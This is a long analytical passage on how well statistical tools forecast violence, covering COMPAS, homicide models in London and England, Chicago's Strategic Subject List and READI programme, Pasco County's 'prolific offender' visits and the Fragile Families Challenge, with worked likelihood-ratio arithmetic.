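More data can make a flag worse if the data partly reflect how often the police stop someone. Many risk tools add up past arrests, missed court dates and similar entries on a person's record. In a heavily policed district, people who will never be violent end up with more of these entries.

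The effect grows when a tool counts several marks together. Suppose each of three marks appears on the records of 15% of harmless people in a lightly policed district and 35% in a heavily policed one, independently of the others. Each mark is a little over twice as common in the second district, but the chance of having all three is 0.15³, or 0.3%, in the first district and 0.35³, or 4.3%, in the second. A tool that flags anyone with all three marks will therefore flag harmless people nearly thirteen times as often in the second district.

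Pollanen gives a fuller example with ten marks that tend to occur together. In both groups, 3% of people will be violent, and these people have the same pattern of marks in each group, so the flag catches 62.4% of them in either one.

| | Less policed | More policed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless people with a given mark | 15% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
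| Flags that are right | 64% | 11% |

Both groups are equally dangerous, but a flag is six times as likely to be right in the first. Changing the cut-off cannot fully make up for this, because the marks carry less information about people in the second group. Pollanen calls the result a "surveillance ceiling".

The size of the gap depends on the invented numbers. Heavier policing should also put more marks on the records of people who will be violent, which makes them easier to catch. When Pollanen allows for a modest effect of this kind, the sixfold gap shrinks to about fivefold. It would shrink further if policing increased the marks on both groups' records in similar proportion.

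Pollanen's check against the Broward data is much less persuasive than the arithmetic. Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence. But any group with higher counts will have disproportionately many people above a high cut-off, whether the higher counts come from policing or from crime. Pollanen presents the figures as an illustration, not proof of what caused the gap.

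When medium and high scores are counted as flags, the likelihood ratio in ProPublica's fuller violence file is 1.62 for Black defendants and 2.03 for white defendants, a difference that Pollanen's model would predict. Yet 21% of the flags on Black defendants were right, compared with 17% of those on white defendants, because police rearrested a larger share of Black defendants for violence. If heavier policing accounts for some of the difference in rearrests, the flags on Black defendants were right less often than they appear, though how much less can't be determined from the arrest records.

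### A stricter cut-off

A tool's likelihood ratio can vary with the cut-off used to flag people. ProPublica's violence flag included medium scores and identified 53% of the people later rearrested for violence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.89. Pollanen's stricter flag identified 40%, with a ratio of 4.3. The two analyses used different data files, so the cut-off doesn't explain the whole increase.

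Pollanen's "wall" is therefore a limit on the flags that courts now use. A stricter flag could be right half the time, but it would have to be so strict that in practice it would never be raised. Suppose that the scores of future offenders and of everyone else follow bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.65, the same as the Public Safety Assessment's. At a 3% base rate, a flag that was right half the time would catch fewer than one in a hundred million of the future offenders.

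Real scores don't have to follow bell curves, and a few people may be far more dangerous than the curves imply. But a court would need evidence from that extreme group, and in most counties the group would be too small to show how often its members offend.

### The defendants who stayed in jail

Base rates come from defendants whom judges released. If judges lock up the most dangerous defendants, the rate among all defendants is higher than the records show, and flags would be right more often across the whole group. Pollanen considers this the strongest objection to the argument, but says it makes the analysis "more conservative". It makes the analysis less conservative, because a higher base rate lowers the standard a tool has to meet.

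The effect may still be small. Pollanen cites a study by Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang that relied on defendants being assigned roughly at random to strict or lenient judges. Releasing the defendants on whom such judges disagree raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. The study is reasonable evidence about these borderline defendants, but much weaker evidence about those whom every judge would detain. Even if the true base rate were 6% rather than 3%, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 16 for half its flags to be right.

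Pollanen also argues that if detained defendants are far more dangerous, judges are already identifying them without the software. The software could still help, because it gives proper weight to age, which a judge may overlook. A judge may also notice a threat that COMPAS has no question about. If other evidence already put a defendant's risk at 30%, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4.3 would raise it to about 65%, as long as the flag didn't repeat that evidence. In practice the two would overlap a lot, because both rely heavily on the same criminal record.

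### Uses that need less than even odds

Federal law allows detention for dangerousness only on "clear and convincing evidence". In a survey that Pollanen cites, federal judges on average took this to mean a probability of about 75%. A flag that is right 12% of the time falls far short of that by itself, though many other decisions require much less certainty.

Suppose a probation service can closely supervise only half of its clients. In one of Lin and colleagues' groups, 9% of people on probation went back to prison or jail. The half whom untrained people thought riskiest included 58% of those who went back, hardly better than picking at random. The half with the highest LSI-R scores included 74%, and the half chosen by Lin and colleagues' own model included 80%. LSI-R scores would therefore be a good basis for deciding where to send probation officers, if supervision helps, but a terrible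 basis for locking up everyone in the higher-scoring half, since only about 13% of them were reincarcerated.

Parole boards can also use forecasts to release more people. In an earlier study, Laqueur and Copus estimated that by choosing the lowest-risk prisoners, a parole board could have more than doubled the share it released without raising the arrest rate, either overall or for violent felonies. They also estimated that it could have removed racial disparities in release at the same time. The board would only have needed to find a large group of prisoners who were unlikely to be violent. When an offence is rare, that is much easier than identifying the few who will commit it.

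The word "high" hides the difference between these uses. The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) recommends that risk tools give a figure, such as a 7% probability of arrest for a violent felony before trial, instead of a label or a score out of ten. Pollanen would go further and warn judges, on reports used for detention, that a flag for violence is right about one time in nine.

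## Forecasting homicide in London and the Ministry of Justice project

In 2023, researchers at the University of Cambridge reported that a machine-learning model had identified 78% of the domestic homicides in a set of records from London's Metropolitan Police. Killings by partners and relatives should be harder to forecast than the violent arrests that COMPAS is designed to predict, because they are far rarer.

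They had searched the force's database for domestic abuse cases from 2009 to 2019 and kept only the most serious: murder, attempted murder, conspiracy to murder, poisoning and intentional grievous bodily harm. That left 2,500 cases, 237 of them homicides, each with 13 facts about the offence, offender and victim. Ten models used these facts to predict whether each case was a homicide. A further model, a decision tree, learned how best to combine the ten predictions. Statisticians call this arrangement a "super learner", and it usually does at least as well as the best model in it.

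The combined model had a recall (sensitivity) of 77.64%, a precision of 18.61% and an AUC of 0.71. It therefore identified about 184 of the 237 homicides and wrongly flagged about 805 of the other 2,263 cases. The police's risk ratings identified only about half as many homicides, with similar precision, and did little better than chance. The model clearly improves on those ratings, but its scores may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the final version based on its results on the same 2,500 cases and kept none back for a final test.

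They also ranked it above the Lethality Assessment Programme, an American screening questionnaire for police officers, to which they gave an AUC of only 0.37. That comparison looks wrong. For a yes-or-no flag, AUC is the average of the share of homicides flagged and the share of other cases not flagged. The London model's 0.71 is exactly this average. The American screen flagged about 93% of homicides, so by the same calculation its AUC would be at least 0.46, even if it flagged every other case too. A second American tool, the Danger Assessment, slightly beat the London model on both recall and precision. But it works only for female victims, and it includes intimate questions that its designers meant for medical settings.

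### Killings that had already happened

All 237 victims were already dead when their cases entered the data. The model compared killings with attempted murders and other grave attacks, using details of the attacks. The developers never used it to predict whether a killing would follow an earlier, less serious incident. They acknowledge that their label marks cases that were homicides, not cases that later became homicides, and say that police would have to retrain the model on the second kind before using it.

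The difference between the two groups is also partly luck. Thornton (2017), in *Police Attempts to Predict Domestic Murder and Serious Assaults*, notes that whether an attack ends as murder or attempted murder may depend as much on the speed and quality of medical care as on the attacker's intent. A model trained to separate the two groups may therefore learn which attacks are hardest to survive, which is little help in predicting who will attack.

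### From the sample to a year of police work

The developers' other stated limit is that they included only the most serious cases. Nearly one case in ten in their sample was a homicide, and the precision of 18.61% depends on that proportion.

The odds rule removes the effect of the sample's base rate. The odds that a flag was right were 18.61 to 81.39, or 0.229. The prior odds were 237 to 2,263, or 0.105. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, which is lower than the strict COMPAS flag's.

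The same researchers estimate that London has about 25 domestic homicides a year and that its police deal with 7,595 domestic abuse offences a month, or 91,140 a year. The table applies the model's recall and false positive rate to those numbers.

| | Study sample | A year in London |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 2,500 | 91,140 |
| Homicides | 237 | 25 |
| Homicides flagged | 184 | 19 |
| Other cases flagged | 805 | about 32,400 |
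| Flags that are right | 1 in 5 | about 1 in 1,700 |

This assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same in ordinary casework as in the sample, which might not be true. It could be higher, because a murder is probably easier to tell apart from a shouting match than from an attempted murder. It could also be lower, because an officer at an early incident doesn't have the details of a killing that hasn't happened yet. The calculation also counts offences instead of couples, so a woman who reports her husband five times would give the model five chances to flag him. None of these corrections is likely to be large enough to make the forecast reliable. If the ratio were ten times as high, about one flag in 170 would be right. It would have to be about 3,600 for half the flags to be right.

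The developers suggest that a stricter cut-off might raise precision to 50% but would miss far more homicides. Reaching that precision in their sample would require a likelihood ratio of about 9.5. With the same ratio, about one flag in 380 would be correct in a year of London casework.

The researchers never proposed arresting anyone because of a flag, and they describe the model's output as suggestive. They also point out that preventing even one domestic homicide would be valuable, since each costs the country an estimated £2.2 million. Preventing all 19 killings that the model flagged would save about £42 million, or £1,300 for each flag. A phone call or a visit from a support worker might cost less than that, and might also reduce abuse that was never going to be fatal. But the police would have to follow up more than a third of all domestic abuse offences, and nobody knows how many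 killings this would prevent.

### Thames Valley

Thornton, who was chief constable of Thames Valley Police, had tested forecasts that officers made before the violence occurred. Thornton took all 118 "deadly" domestic cases in the force's area from 2007 to 2009, including attempted murders and grievous bodily harm with intent, and looked up how officers had last rated the risk to each victim. The officers had based their ratings on a questionnaire called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment) or its predecessor.

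| Last rating before the attack | Deadly cases |
| --- | --- |
| High risk | 5 |
| Medium risk | 21 |
| Standard risk | 21 |
| Rating missing | 6 |
| No earlier police contact with the victim | 65 |

In 55% of the cases, police had no record of earlier domestic contact with the victim, and in another 21% they had recorded only one. The neighbouring Hampshire force found no earlier contact in 48% of its cases. If London is similar, a method that starts from a recorded abuse offence cannot flag about half of the killings.

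Thirteen of the 118 cases were murders. The paper is inconsistent about how many of those victims had previous contact with police, but officers had rated none of them high risk.

Over the same three years, officers gave 2,721 high-risk ratings that were not followed by deadly violence, many of them concerning the same people. Of the 1,745 victims rated high risk, five later suffered a deadly attack, or about one in 350. Some of the others may have been protected by their rating, because high-risk cases go to a panel of agencies that plans how to protect the victim. Thornton had no data to test this. But for the rating to have been right for half of these victims, the panels would have had to prevent more than 800 deadly attacks, about seven times as many as took place in the whole area. Prevention also cannot explain the 42 deadly cases that officers had rated medium or standard risk.

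The ratings may still have carried some information. Officers completed about 31,000 risk assessments in 2009/10. If the other years were similar, officers rated roughly 3% of cases high risk, while 11% of the deadly cases with a known rating had been rated high. That would give a likelihood ratio between 3 and 4, better than the London model's, although it rests on only five cases.

Thornton blames how the questionnaire was developed. Analysts in London had studied 30 domestic murders and listed features they noticed, such as stalking and recent separation. They added pregnancy or a new baby after it appeared in two of the 30 cases. They didn't check how common these features were in abusive relationships that never became fatal. Thornton calls this the "hindsight fallacy", which amounts to estimating the questionnaire's sensitivity but not its false positive rate.

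Thornton also compared men who had carried out the deadly attacks with 150 men arrested for violence of any kind. The deadly attackers had fewer earlier arrests for violence, 2.5 on average against 3.8, and were older when first arrested for it. This doesn't fit the common view that domestic killers escalate through a series of recorded assaults. The biggest difference was in police markers for suicidal behaviour, which 19% of the deadly attackers had, compared with 6% of the others. But Thornton collected the markers some years later and couldn't tell which ones officers had added after the attack. A man who tried to kill himself after killing his wife, for example, would get a marker too late for anyone to use it to warn her. The London model has the same flaw, because it also used information from after the point when a forecast would have been useful.

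The systematic review *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* concludes that most such killings come at the end of a long conflict, and that 67–75% follow earlier violence in the relationship. The two findings are compatible if much of the earlier violence never reaches the police.

Forecasts of more common violence can draw on more cases. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) examines calls to Greater Manchester Police about couples and former couples. A sexual offence or an attack causing injury followed 11.8% of the calls within a year. Officers' high-risk ratings were right 15.6% of the time, hardly better than picking calls at random, and missed 89% of the calls that led to further violence. A machine-learning model based on two years of criminal history did better, and adding the answers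 to the DASH questionnaire improved it only slightly. Grogger and colleagues suggest using the model to decide which calls officers should attend first, followed by a more careful assessment. They thought grievous bodily harm alone was "essentially unforecastable" because it accounted for about 1% of their cases, so they didn't try to forecast it.

### Nearly 40,000 reports in Australia

An Australian study published in 2026 avoided the hindsight fallacy by starting with every family violence report that police in the state of Victoria recorded over seven months. Its researchers describe it in Police Professional's *Can we predict domestic homicide?* (2026). There were 38,454 reports, according to slides by Spivak, one of the team. The researchers then searched police databases for killings and near-fatal attacks over the next 12 months and found 55.

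The researchers stress that more than 99% of the people with any given warning sign did not go on to kill or nearly kill. Of the 7,337 people recorded as having threatened a partner or relative with serious harm or death, for example, 99.84% did not. That sounds like a damning result for the warning sign, but an attack this rare would produce a figure above 99% for almost any sign. A comparison with the whole group is more informative:

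| | People or reports | Followed by a fatal or near-fatal attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All reports | 38,454 | 0.14% |
| Past threats of serious harm or death | 7,337 | 0.16% |
| Jealous and controlling behaviour | 12,123 | 0.13% |

People who had made threats were hardly more dangerous than average (a likelihood ratio of about 1.1), and jealous and controlling people were no more dangerous at all (about 0.9). The true ratios could be somewhat higher, because there were only 12 attackers in the second row and 16 in the third, and police may have protected some of the people who seemed to be in most danger. But ratios anywhere near those of COMPAS or the VRAG look very unlikely. Combining the signs didn't help much either, since every combination the researchers tried was wrong more than 99% of the time.

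Earlier research had found that women whose partners killed them were more likely than other abused women to have experienced threats, stalking and strangulation. The Australian researchers don't dispute this. They argue that such behaviour calls for treatment, victim support and sometimes custody because it is harmful, whether or not it predicts a killing. They accept that following people for ten years might have improved the forecasts, but police have to decide what to do over the next few weeks or months.

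The figures for past threats have little bearing on detection of intention, in which police investigate a particular threat when somebody reports it.

### The Homicide Prediction Project

In 2021 the British Prime Minister asked the Ministry of Justice to find out whether better data sharing between police and probation services could help predict serious violence by people on probation. The ministry called the resulting work the Homicide Prediction Project. The public learned of it mainly through Statewatch, a civil liberties charity that obtained internal documents under freedom-of-information law and published them in April 2025.

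The ministry set out its aims in a reply to one of these requests, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023). It wanted to review the characteristics that make a person more likely to commit homicide, try newer statistical techniques, and learn whether police records would add anything to its own. It planned to use probation files, probation officers' risk assessments, prison records, the Police National Computer and data from local forces. The work was for "research purposes only", would not affect any individual's treatment, and was not meant to give police predictions.

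Statewatch wasn't reassured, and pointed to references in the documents to "future operationalisation". Desmarais reports in *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* that the ministry's data protection assessment included a promise of a final report that would consider putting the work into operation or using it to develop policy. This doesn't contradict the ministry's statement, because research that doesn't affect individuals can still lead to a tool that is used on them. In its internal *Full Risk Assessment*, the ministry rated the danger of "function creep", the use of data for purposes other than the one they were collected for, as very low. It promised to delete the police data when the project ended. It also rated the chance that the public would disagree with the project's aim as "rare", and noted in support that the Prime Minister's office had commissioned the project.

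Officials and Statewatch disagreed most sharply about whose records the ministry had used. Officials said they used data only on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch said Greater Manchester Police had shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The data-sharing agreement also covered markers for mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, which the ministry expected to have "significant predictive power".

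Part of this may be a misunderstanding. According to GB News' *Labour working on 'dystopian murder prediction tool' to identify killers*, the agreement lists the age at which a person first appeared in police records as a victim. Many convicted people have also been victims, so such an entry could describe someone in the ministry's group. According to the ministry's final report, about 8% of that group, or some 23,000 people from two forces, had local police data. The published documents don't show whether the agreement allowed for far more people than the police supplied or the ministry received records it didn't use.

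Statewatch also objected that data from biased policing would produce biased forecasts, a problem the Broward arrest records illustrate. It cited the ministry's finding that its existing reoffending predictors worked less well for Black offenders than for white ones.

Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data* reported that the ministry had renamed the project "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The new name was less alarming, and also more accurate because the project had never been only about homicide.

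### What the ministry found

The Ministry of Justice published the results on 16 December 2025 in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used records of 274,811 people who had a conviction and a full risk assessment before 2015. From information available at the start of 2015, they tried to predict who would be convicted of serious violence in the following nine years. Serious violence included murder, manslaughter, wounding, arson endangering life and some firearms offences. Only 4.2% of the group were convicted of such an offence, 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women.

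Unlike the London model, theirs was a real test of forecasting because it used facts recorded before the violence. Among people whose records were not used to build the model, 18% of the flags on men and 4.5% of the flags on women were correct. The figure for women is unreliable because too few of them were violent.

For men, that precision is almost the same as the London model's, even though the outcome was half as common in this population. The likelihood ratio was about 4.7, but the cut-off was much stricter. Setchi and colleagues don't give the model's sensitivity, but its other scores on the data used to build it imply that it flagged about 4% of men and identified only about one in six of those who went on to commit serious violence. Its accuracy was 93.5%, below the 95.5% achieved by predicting that nobody would be violent.

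A flag for homicide alone would be wrong much more often. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year, compared with more than 4,600 convictions for homicide and the "homicide-like" offences on the ministry's list. If homicides made up the same share of the violence in this group, only about 2% of the flagged men would kill someone in nine years.

Neither newer methods nor more data helped much. The researchers started with over 1,500 variables, and a model with 40 of them did about as well as larger ones. They recommend an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable so that staff can see what raised a score. On their main measure, roughly the average precision across all cut-offs, it scored 0.139. Logistic regression, the older method the ministry already uses, scored 0.137, and guessing would score 0.045.

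Adding local police data did not improve the model, but the researchers had these records for so few people that they could easily have missed a modest improvement. The disputed health information was also mostly a weak predictor. No health variable was among the 100 most useful for men, and the only strong one for women was psychological problems such as depression. Much of this information came from what offenders had told probation officers, so better medical records might be more informative. The ministry says using them would first require a thorough legal and ethical review.

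Violence in prison was the most precise warning sign for men. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the group to commit serious violence later. That works out to about 17% of them, so for the few men it applied to, this one fact was about as reliable as a flag from the whole model.

Setchi and colleagues found no clear differences in false positive rates between ethnic groups after adjusting for age, other characteristics and rates of serious violence. This only partly answers Statewatch's criticism, because adjusting for different conviction rates would hide any bias in whom the police catch.

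The researchers left out anyone who spent 90% or more of the nine years in custody, because people in prison have less opportunity to offend. But someone who committed a murder in the spring of 2015 and went straight to prison for it would also have spent more than 90% of the period there. The rule therefore removes many of the people who killed soonest, whom a probation officer would most want to know about.

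Setchi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict whether an individual will commit an offence like this "with any high certainty", and that such an offence depends on how people react to situations they may never face. Some of the apparent false alarms may be people who did not offend because probation officers supervised them well. The findings concern reoffending by people with convictions, 64% of whom had already committed a violent offence, and Setchi and colleagues warn that other factors are probably more important for a first serious offence.

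### Where the work stands

The ministry says that the project produced research and no working tool. But the report recommends adding prison incidents to future risk predictors and building them with newer techniques, so parts of the work may still reach people on probation. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* reports that the existing risk prediction system was used for 9,420 assessments in a single week, and that the government planned to replace it in 2026 with a new digital tool.

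Setchi and colleagues also encourage police forces to pool their records and build their own predictors, preferably limited to people with convictions. West Midlands Police, one of the two forces that supplied data, was already testing a model to predict who will move from minor to serious offences, but officers were not yet using the model in their work when the ministry's report came out.

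## Chicago's lists of people likely to shoot or be shot

Chicago's police began giving officers forecasts about named people in 2013. The Strategic Subject List at first forecast who would be murdered. Later versions predicted who would be a "party to violence", meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting, and gave each person a single score covering both.

A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology based the first version of the list on research showing that murder victims are often linked to one another through arrests. The model counted two kinds of link over five years, giving recent ones more weight. A person had a first-degree link if police had arrested them together with a future murder victim, and a second-degree link if they had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with a future victim. Each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before,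 so people with many links had estimated risks thousands of times higher than the general public's. The team capped the figure at "500+" because the formula was unreliable for such high values.

Police headquarters planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of the city's 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. Staff then changed the list based on their own intelligence, so the 426 people on it in March 2013 weren't simply the 426 highest scorers.

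In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this first version for RAND, an American research organisation. They found that headquarters had left commanders to decide what to do about the people listed. In most districts, officers just visited people at home or approached them when they happened to see them. In one district, the commander and a charity worker visited people to warn them of the risk of being killed. At the meetings where commanders reported to headquarters, more than two-thirds of the presentations didn't mention the list. Some senior officers did give advice, which included looking for ways to detain listed people for longer, even though they were listed as likely murder victims.

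### What happened to the 426

Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list came out. Saunders and colleagues counted the victims in each group:

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Linked to a murder victim through arrests | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Other people with an arrest record | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No arrest record | about 2 million | 85 | under 0.01% |

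People on the list were killed at nearly 50 times the rate for the city as a whole, so the arrest links clearly helped identify people at higher risk. Saunders and colleagues' figure of 233 times is relative to people with no criminal record. Even so, 423 of the 426 people on the list survived the year, and 402 of the 405 victims were not on it.

The police refused to choose names for the list at random, so the researchers compared the people on it with unlisted people who had similar scores, ages and criminal records. Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month after the list appeared, but the researchers found similar falls when they repeated the analysis as if the list had started several months earlier.

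The only clear difference was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. This figure is based on nine arrested people from the list and five from the comparison group, and it was one of five outcomes tested, so the difference could be a fluke. If it is real, the list might have provoked shootings or helped police solve them. Saunders and colleagues think the second is more likely. Listed people had more contact with police, but that didn't explain the arrests, and the police said they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

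That habit makes later versions harder to judge. According to the developers, 29% of the 400 people an improved model ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months, but that figure may include people arrested partly because they were on the list.

### From 426 names to 400,000 scores

By July 2018 the police had scored 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, even for a minor, non-violent offence. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the police had no identification number for them.

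All officers could look up the scores, and from 2015 the scores also appeared in arrest reports. The police used them to refer people to a programme that offered social services, but anyone the programme visited could face harsher charges if arrested again. Commanders could also consider a high score when choosing people for tougher prosecution. The sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors had all received some of the scores, although senior police staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had them.

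The data were poor as well. The police didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and some records showed people committing crimes after they had died. One commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed 16% as members. RAND evaluated the first version, but the police were using the fifth by the time it published the results, and nobody had evaluated the versions in between.

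The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. They had received $3.8 million in grants to develop the models but had never obtained a copy of the algorithm from the Illinois Institute of Technology, so they couldn't have continued the programme without the institute.

### A better forecast of who will be shot

The strongest evidence that such forecasts can work also comes from Chicago. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) used two decades of police records on 643,975 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. The model included 1,411 facts about each person, such as past arrests and injuries and the records of people involved in the same incidents.

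They chose to predict victims because records of offenders are incomplete. In the early 2010s, fewer than 10% of Chicago's non-fatal shootings led to an arrest. But nearly everyone who is shot goes to hospital, and Illinois hospitals must report gunshot wounds to the police.

Heller and colleagues built the model on data from earlier periods and tested it on a later one. The model ranked 327,181 people, and 83 of the top 500 (16.6%) were shot within 18 months. That is 19 times the rate for everyone ranked and 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

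By the odds rule, this is a likelihood ratio of about 23 among the people ranked, compared with 4.3 for the strict COMPAS flag. So police records can pick out a small group at extreme risk, at least of being shot. But the top 500 included only 2% of the city's 4,244 shooting victims. A third of the victims had too little recent contact with police for the model to rank them. For half of the top 500 to be shot, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 115.

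The model's risk estimates were accurate on average for Black and white people, and slightly too high for the Hispanic people it ranked as most at risk. But offering help only to the highest scorers would leave out almost all women, possibly including many victims of domestic violence. The model's complexity also helped less than one might expect. The 4,244 people ranked highest included 486 future victims under the full model, compared with 419 under a simple linear formula using ten facts.

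Heller and colleagues argue that the predictions are accurate enough to guide offers of help. They estimate that each gunshot injury costs society about $2.3 million, so a programme that halved the risk for the 500 people with the highest predicted risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person. Helping someone who would never have been shot wastes money but probably does that person no harm.

They oppose using the forecasts to direct police. Five out of six people in the top 500 were not shot, and people can lose their liberty through police attention. The model predicts who will be shot, and they have no evidence that it would also identify the shooters. A score alone may not meet the legal standard for stopping someone in a car, let alone arresting them.

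### Jobs and therapy

A closely related model helped choose men for READI Chicago, a programme that offered 18 months of paid work and group cognitive behavioural therapy. The therapy teaches people to notice and change the thoughts that lead them into trouble. Community outreach workers and staff in jails, prisons and the parole service referred other men. The researchers gave the police no information about the men the model picked.

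*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which a lottery decided which of 2,456 men would be offered a place in a programme. The men referred were in great danger. Over 20 months there were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the control group, 52 times the city's average rate. Of the men offered a place, 55% turned up at least once.

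The main result was disappointing. Before the trial, the researchers had chosen a combined measure of serious violence as their test of success, and READI had no detectable effect on it. The three parts of the measure moved in different directions:

| Outcome over 20 months | Change among participants |
| --- | --- |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 65% lower |
| Being shot or killed | 12% lower |
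| Arrests for other serious violence | 11% higher |

The first figure means about 2.2 fewer arrests per 100 participants. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 13% of the time, after adjusting for the three outcomes tested. The other two changes could easily be due to chance.

Bhatt and colleagues also weighted each crime by its cost to society. By that measure, READI produced a statistically significant saving of $182,000 to $916,000 per participant, at least four times what the program cost. They had planned this analysis in advance too, but the result depends heavily on a small number of shootings, because shootings cost society far more than other crimes.

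Among men referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%. These men were also shot or killed 43% less often, although this result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance after adjustment. Men the algorithm referred had higher predicted risks on average but showed no such benefit. Among the outreach workers' referrals, violence fell only for men the algorithm also rated as high risk.

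A forecast that a man will be shot doesn't show whether a job and therapy will prevent it. Outreach workers often passed over men they thought weren't ready to change. They also knew things about risk that police records don't contain, since the men they referred were involved in more gun violence than the algorithm's referrals with similar scores. The therapy may have mattered more than the wages. *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which employment programmes alone did not reduce violence.

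### Pasco County

In Pasco County, Florida, north of Tampa, sheriff's deputies kept visiting a boy's home until his family moved away. The sheriff's office used a points system to draw up a list of "prolific offenders" whom it expected to commit more crimes. According to the Institute for Justice's *VICTORY*, the list covered hundreds of people, many of them under 18.

Deputies went to their homes repeatedly, sometimes at night, without suspecting them of any particular crime. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) describes deputies looking for reasons to fine the families, such as long grass, missing house numbers and unvaccinated pets. In one video, a deputy tells a woman that she is getting citations because her son is on the list. A deputy wrote in an email that the aim was "to get them to move away or go to prison". Another boasted in his performance review that he had helped get people evicted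 from thirteen addresses, and his supervisor praised him.

Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, which represented the families in court, but the emails and videos came from the sheriff's office. The office defended the programme in 2022. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) quotes a spokeswoman saying the programme connected past offenders with help and had reduced crime.

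Four residents, one on the list and three with children on it, sued in 2021. The court ruled that the sheriff's written policies were not unconstitutional in themselves, but left a trial to decide whether deputies had violated these residents' rights. The two sides settled in December 2024, just before the trial. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), they accepted that the visits had gone beyond what the law allows any member of the public who knocks on a door, and had interfered with family life. The sheriff promised not to bring back the programme or anything substantially similar, and the residents received $105,000.

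The agreement comes close to an admission that the programme was unconstitutional, and the Institute for Justice presents it as one. But the sheriff denies liability in the agreement, and no court ever ruled on the visits.

### How often a flag needs to be right

A simple inequality shows why a forecast can be good enough for READI but not for Pasco's deputies. Let *p* be the share of flags that are right, *B* the benefit of acting on a correct flag and *C* the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting on the flags does more good than harm if

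*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*/*B*

The left-hand side is the odds that a flag is right. If a wrong flag does as much harm as a correct one does good, at least half the flags must be right for acting on the forecast to be worthwhile. For Heller and colleagues' top 500, the odds are about 1 to 5, so a wrong flag must do less than a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good.

The main cost of offering help is money, and it is the same for everyone who takes part. Bhatt and colleagues' figures imply that READI cost roughly $50,000 per participant. If a gunshot injury costs $2.3 million and READI halved a man's risk of being shot, it would pay for itself for anyone with a risk above about 4%. The top 500, at 16.6%, are far above that. But if READI cut the risk by only 12%, the trial's uncertain estimate for all participants, the threshold would be about 18%, and the top 500 would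 fall just short of it. Both thresholds would be lower if the calculations included any shootings that the men would have committed themselves.

Pasco's visits look much worse by this test. If the county's list had been as precise as the Chicago model, and one in six people on it would have committed a serious crime, deputies would still have harassed five harmless people and their parents for each dangerous person. The benefit of a correct flag is also doubtful, since a future offender whose family moves away can commit the crime elsewhere.

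Chicago's police used the same score as a reason both to offer people services and to prosecute them harder. The Office of Inspector General recommended that any future programme define the permitted uses of its scores in advance, give the scores only to people who need them, and check how those people use them. READI's researchers had gone further by keeping their forecasts from the police.

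## The Fragile Families Challenge: forecasting lives from childhood records

Chicago's models could only rank people whom the police already knew. Forecasting a first serious offence years before anyone intends it would require records from childhood. Some of the best come from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study. It enrolled children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, and oversampled children of unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families around the time of the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15.

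In 2017, data from the Fragile Families study, which has since been renamed, were used for a public prediction competition. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams took part. The data covered more than 4,200 families, with 12,942 facts about each one up to the child's ninth year. The organisers showed the teams what had happened by age 15 in half the families and asked them to predict the outcomes for others, which were held back.

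The six outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit" (a measure of perseverance), the household's material hardship and eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or gone through job training. None of them was crime. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, a paper on measuring predictions, gives base rates of 6% for eviction, 21% for layoffs and 23% for job training.

The organisers scored the teams by R², the proportion by which a model reduces squared error compared with predicting the average for everybody. Predicting the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression using four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the results "sobering".

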